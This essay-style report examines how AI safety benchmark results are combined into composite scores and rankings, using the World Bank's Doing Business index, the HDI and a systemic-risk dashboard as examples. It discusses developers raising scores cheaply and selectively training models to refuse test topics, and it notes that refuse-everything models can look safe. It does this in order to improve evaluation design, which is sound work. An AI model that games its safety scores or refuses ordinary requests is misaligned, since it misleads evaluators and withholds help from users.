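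The Center for Global Development, a think tank, calculated that India's celebrated rise in the index also came mostly from new methods. Devarajan, a senior director at the World Bank, credited India's reforms instead and said that rank changes caused by new methods were not a valid criticism of the index. He would be right if the new method were better and readers compared countries only within one edition. But governments and newspapers used the index to follow countries over time, and India's government had set out to improve its rank.

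Even when the method is held constant, the trend can depend on which method is used. The bank didn't change its method between the 2016 and 2017 data, and Chile's published rank improved. Under Romer's fixed set of variables, Chile's rank fell over the same year, even though its score rose, because other countries improved more. Romer warned against reading much into one-year changes.

Morck and Shou suggested that the bank publish a second set of indicators and rankings, based only on components that had not changed, for people who wanted to follow progress. They also preferred that the bank add new indicators rather than change old ones. When it began to account for equal treatment of women, for example, the bank altered three existing indicators but recalculated past values for only one of them. A separate indicator would have made the new concern visible and kept the old series comparable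 over time.

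## One number or a table of results: how to report the choices

Builders could avoid most of these arguments by publishing the separate results and no overall score. Ravallion (2011), in *Mashup Indices of Development*, comes close to recommending this. He uses "mashup index" for a composite whose makers get little or no guidance from existing theory and practice. GDP is also a composite, but economists have reasons to weight goods by market prices, and a long literature on when those prices are a poor guide. The maker of a mashup index can freely choose the components, weights and formula, which Ravallion calls "moving parts", limited only by the available data. One of his examples is *Newsweek*'s 2010 list of the world's best countries, which ranked Finland first. He couldn't work out what "best" meant, and when he put all the weight on health, Finland dropped to 17th.

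Most AI safety composites fit this definition. Their builders have a theoretical formula for expected harm, but nobody has good figures for how common each harmful request is or how much damage an average failure does, so in practice they can choose the weights as freely as *Newsweek* could.

Ravallion prefers separate indicators partly because people usually have to take a composite apart before they can act on it. Suppose a government can give each district either cash or services, and some districts have low incomes but good public services while others have the reverse. A composite poverty index would show which districts are worst off overall, but the government needs the two separate figures to decide which to give each district. Similarly, a developer with a disappointing safety score needs the separate results to decide what to improve. Ravallion also doubts that publishing an index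 leads people to debate its weights. The HDI had given its three components equal weight for 20 years, and he found it hard to believe that its makers had got this right the first time.

He still doesn't want to abandon such indices. He accepts that a single figure can correct an overly narrow view of a problem, as the HDI did for people who looked only at income. He concludes that makers should give clearer warnings and users should be more critical.

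### Decisions that need one answer

MLCommons designed its overall grade for yes-or-no decisions, and Ghosh and colleagues list three: whether to release a system, buy it or permit its use. The separate hazard grades are for experts, who may know which hazards matter most in a particular deployment. In the earlier version, Vidgen and colleagues compared their grades to age ratings for films, star ratings for car safety and traffic-light labels on food. British food labels are a compromise, because they show separate colours for fat, saturated fat, sugar and salt, which shoppers have to combine themselves.

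A buyer with a table of results still has to combine them to reach a yes-or-no decision. Picking the model that wins the most columns is majority rule, rejecting any model with an alarming cell is using the minimum, and reading only the first column gives it all the weight. The buyer may not notice using one of these rules, and nobody else can see or criticise it, whereas anyone can criticise a published formula, provided its makers explain the weights.

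A table of results still involves aggregation. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), a paper on the EU AI Act, notes that many popular measures, such as F scores, already combine more detailed ones. It argues for reporting measures separately because each then has to reach a satisfactory level on its own. *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) suggests publishing the separate results first, then letting a decision maker propose weights for one specified deployment and validating those weights separately. It mainly warns against scores that mix excessive refusal with harmful compliance. If 80% of a test's prompts are harmless, a model that answers everything scores 80% and a model that refuses everything scores 20%. If 80% are harmful, the two scores swap.

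The World Bank has tried leaving out the overall score. It scrapped its Doing Business ranking in 2021, after an independent investigation found that senior leaders had pressed staff to alter data in China's favour. The replacement, Business Ready, reports scores for three "pillars" and ten topics. Site Selection's *New World Bank Business Ready Rankings Offer a More Transparent Version* reports that when a journalist asked for a final score with a winner, the bank replied that separate scores show countries where they have the most room to improve. The article's headline still uses the word "rankings", and Lawder's Reuters report on the launch opened with the top countries in each pillar. Business Ready also still uses equal weights within each topic, because each topic score is the average of its three pillar scores, according to the World Bank's *General Methodology*.

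When a formula turns a composite score directly into a decision, small differences in the score can matter a great deal. The World Bank allocates cheap loans to poor countries using an index that gives governance about two thirds of the weight. Ravallion found a correlation of 0.96 between this index and an equally weighted version. But under the allocation formula, a country with a 4% higher index gets about 22% more money. He estimated that the extra weight on governance changed the allocation by at least 20% for 31 of 77 countries. If government contracts required a minimum safety score, the choice of weights could matter just as much for models near that minimum.

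### Identical names for different formulas

A score's name may mislead even a reader who wants to check it. *AISafetyBenchExplorer* (Solanke, 2026) catalogues 195 AI safety benchmarks released between 2018 and 2026. It describes the benchmarks and gives each metric's definition, formula and departures from standard usage. Solanke found that metrics with the same label often use different judges, units of analysis and aggregation rules.

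Three benchmarks report a "safety score" but define it differently. In NESSiE it measures whether a model withholds forbidden information, in CASTLE it gives equal weight to several aspects of safety for a particular user, and in MedSafetyBench it is a weighted score for medical safety. The overall scores in the catalogue differ just as much. Some use equal weights, some weight by subject area, and some weight by difficulty. Others are lexicographic: the most important component decides the order, and the rest only break ties.

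NESSiE also shows how much the formula can change a score when the verdicts stay the same. It pairs requests for forbidden information with requests for information that the model is allowed to give, and its joint score counts a pair only if the model handles both correctly. A model that refuses everything is 100% safe and 0% helpful, so its average is 50% but its joint score is 0%. For a model that is 80% safe and 80% helpful, the joint score could be from 60% to 80%, depending on how many of its failures fall on the same pairs.

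Solanke acknowledges that the paper doesn't count these clashes across the whole catalogue, so it shows that they exist but not how common they are. The paper proposes a standard registry in which every benchmark would state its exact metrics, judges and aggregation rules. Published code is a poor substitute, since Solanke classes the code repositories of 137 of the 195 benchmarks as stale.

### A dashboard with adjustable rules

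Software can let readers change the aggregation rules themselves. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) presents a public dashboard built around the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers the code's four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. The results come from 18 models and 1,188 items drawn from 19 public benchmarks.

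Emmerson and colleagues give each model every item in its original form, in four variations, and inside a simulated workplace scenario. They leave the original form out of the score because models may have seen it in training. A switch offers two ways to combine the remaining results. The average uses all of them, while the worst case takes each item's lowest score and averages those. Even in the worst-case score, good results on one risk can offset bad results on another, because the score is averaged across items.

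Scores fall by 15 to 37 points when the worst case replaces the average. Some of that fall is built into the rule. A model that failed 10% of the time at random would fail at least one of five attempts 41% of the time, so its score would drop from 90 to 59. Only 5 of the 153 pairs of models switch places. In one of those pairs, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3.7 Flash are level on the average, at 72.4 and 72.3, but score 35.8 and 49.3 in the worst case. Llama's failures are spread over many more items, so a user who rewords a request has a better chance of getting harmful help from it.

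A slider brings in capability, on the reasoning that a capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The formula is a weighted geometric mean:

score(w) = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the safety score, c is the model's score on a general index of ability, and w is the weight the user chooses. At w = 0 the result is the safety score alone. At w = 1 it is 100 − c, so the safety score has no effect. The table applies the formula to two invented models.

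| Model | Safety | Capability | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 | w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 90 | 73 | 60 | 40 |
| B | 60 | 20 | 60 | 64 | 69 | 80 |

B overtakes A once w passes 0.37. At w = 0.5, even a perfectly safe version of A would score only 63 and stay behind B. This is odd if risk is the chance of misbehaviour multiplied by the damage a model can do, because a model that never misbehaves should then have no risk, however capable it is. Multiplying 100 − s by c would give that result.

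The dashboard also has no control for the weights between benchmarks. Its published scores for AI companies match the result of averaging the graded benchmarks within each risk and then averaging the four risks, with equal weights at each step. This gives each benchmark the following weight in the overall score.

| Risk | Graded benchmarks | Weight of each |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 1 | 25% |
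| CBRN weapons | 2 | 12.5% |
| Cyber offence | 3 | 8.3% |
| Harmful manipulation | 11 | 2.3% |

One set of forced-choice questions on power-seeking and self-preservation therefore counts as much as eleven manipulation benchmarks combined. The dashboard shows every benchmark's score, so readers can work this out, but only if they think to check.

Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 volunteers to explore the dashboard and rate their own understanding. Twenty said they understood what the score represents, but only ten said they understood what it doesn't represent. The sample is small and self-reports are weak evidence of understanding, but the result suggests that people won't learn the limits of a score from switches alone.

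### Choosing the weights that win

Adjustable weights also let people choose the ranking they want. The OECD's Better Life Index covers 11 aspects of life in 36 countries, and visitors to its website can give each aspect a weight from 0 to 5. *Rank-optimal weighting* (Lorenz, Brauer and Lorenz, 2016) used an optimisation program to find the weights that put each country as high as possible. In the 2014 data, 19 of the 36 countries could come first. Poland rose from 26th to first with a weight of 4 on safety, 2 on education and 0 on everything else. Mexico rose from 35th to seventh when only life satisfaction counted.

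Lorenz and colleagues suggest that a country could advertise the weights that favour it most to people who share those priorities. An AI developer could do the same less openly, by quoting a first-place rank without the weights that produced it. On the Code of Practice dashboard, the maker of a weak and unsafe model could set w to 1 and quote the resulting "safety" score.

Limits on the weights reduce this freedom. Lorenz and colleagues propose a minimum weight for every component, much like the limits that left only two possible winners among the six HELM Safety models. Builders can also publish default weights before seeing any results, so that readers can tell when someone uses different ones. Adjustable weights are useful even to sceptics, because they show which results hold whatever the weights. Chile, for example, could rank no higher than 21st because it was fairly weak on every aspect.

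### What developers will improve first

Once a score matters to customers or regulators, its weights influence what developers work on. Ravallion describes a government minister whose president had told him to improve the country's Doing Business rank quickly. The minister picked out the key indicators and raised the rank markedly with a few simple changes in the law. He readily admitted that the changes were unlikely to do much for the country's development.

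A developer who wants to improve its composite score should work where each point takes the least effort. For a weighted mean, this is the category with the highest weight relative to the work needed for a one-point improvement. Suppose a model fails on 12% of hate prompts and 12% of weapons prompts, and the developer has ten weeks. Cutting the hate rate by one point takes one week, and cutting the weapons rate by one point takes five. Suppose also that the two kinds of request are equally common and that a weapons failure does 20 times as much harm. The last column therefore adds the hate rate to 20 times the weapons rate.

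| Scoring rule | Best use of ten weeks | Hate | Weapons | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any work | | 12% | 12% | 252 |
| Equal weights | All on hate | 2% | 12% | 242 |
| Weights of 1 to 20 | All on weapons | 12% | 10% | 212 |
| Worst category | Both equally | 10.3% | 10.3% | 217 |

With equal weights, the developer cuts the composite from 12% to 7% but reduces harm by only 4%. Working on weapons would reduce harm by 16%, but the composite would fall only to 11%, so the developer would look much less successful. Approximate weights are enough to change the developer's choice. Weapons becomes the better choice whenever its weight is more than five times the weight on hate, because five is the ratio of the costs. Real costs usually rise as the easy fixes run out, so even under equal weights a developer would eventually move on from hate, but it would still start there when working on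 weapons would reduce harm more.

The easiest way to raise a grade may not make a model safer, so MLCommons bans some methods. According to Ghosh and colleagues, developers may not study the topics in its hazard categories and train a system to refuse questions about them selectively, and a violation can lead to a permanent ban. Publishing only a table would give developers a less precise target, since they wouldn't know how each buyer weights the columns, but they could still work on the easiest columns and advertise those.

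### What readers need to recompute a score

A reader who can recompute a score can also change a rule and see what happens. That requires more than a link to the raw data. A report should give:

- **Item counts.** Each category needs its number of items and each model's number of unsafe responses. MLCommons has good reason to keep its evaluator models secret, but these counts would let readers recompute its grades without revealing how the evaluators work.
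- **Group membership.** Readers need to know which items belong to which category and which belong to several. They also need to know whether a high score means more refusal or less. The three refusal benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues combined had an average correlation of −0.18, because one of them rewards answering.
- **Weights and the reasons for them.** If categories sit inside larger groups, the report should multiply the weights through and print the total for each benchmark. A reader would then see the 25% and the 2.3% in the Code of Practice dashboard without having to calculate them.
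- **The formula.** This includes the type of mean, any rescaling, the reference models and the rounding. Letter grades alone aren't enough, as the Future of Life Institute's index showed, because readers can recompute only a range.
- **Missing results.** The report should say what happens to failed runs, unreadable answers and tests that a model never took, and the builders should settle this before they see the scores.
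- **Uncertainty.** A score needs an interval for sampling and judging errors, and a rank needs the range it covers under other defensible rules. Ravallion cites an estimate that Georgia, ranked 18th in Doing Business, could have been anywhere from 11th to 59th. He thinks broad groups of countries are easier to defend than exact ranks.
- **A version record.** Every change of rule needs a date, a reason and its effect on existing scores. MLCommons requires anyone who publishes a result to state the benchmark's version and to label results from withdrawn versions as obsolete. The World Bank's *Business Ready 2025* (2025) comes with a package for reproducing its results, and warns that a change in score since 2024 may reflect new methods or wider coverage as well as reforms. To separate these causes, a reader also needs the old data scored under the new rules.
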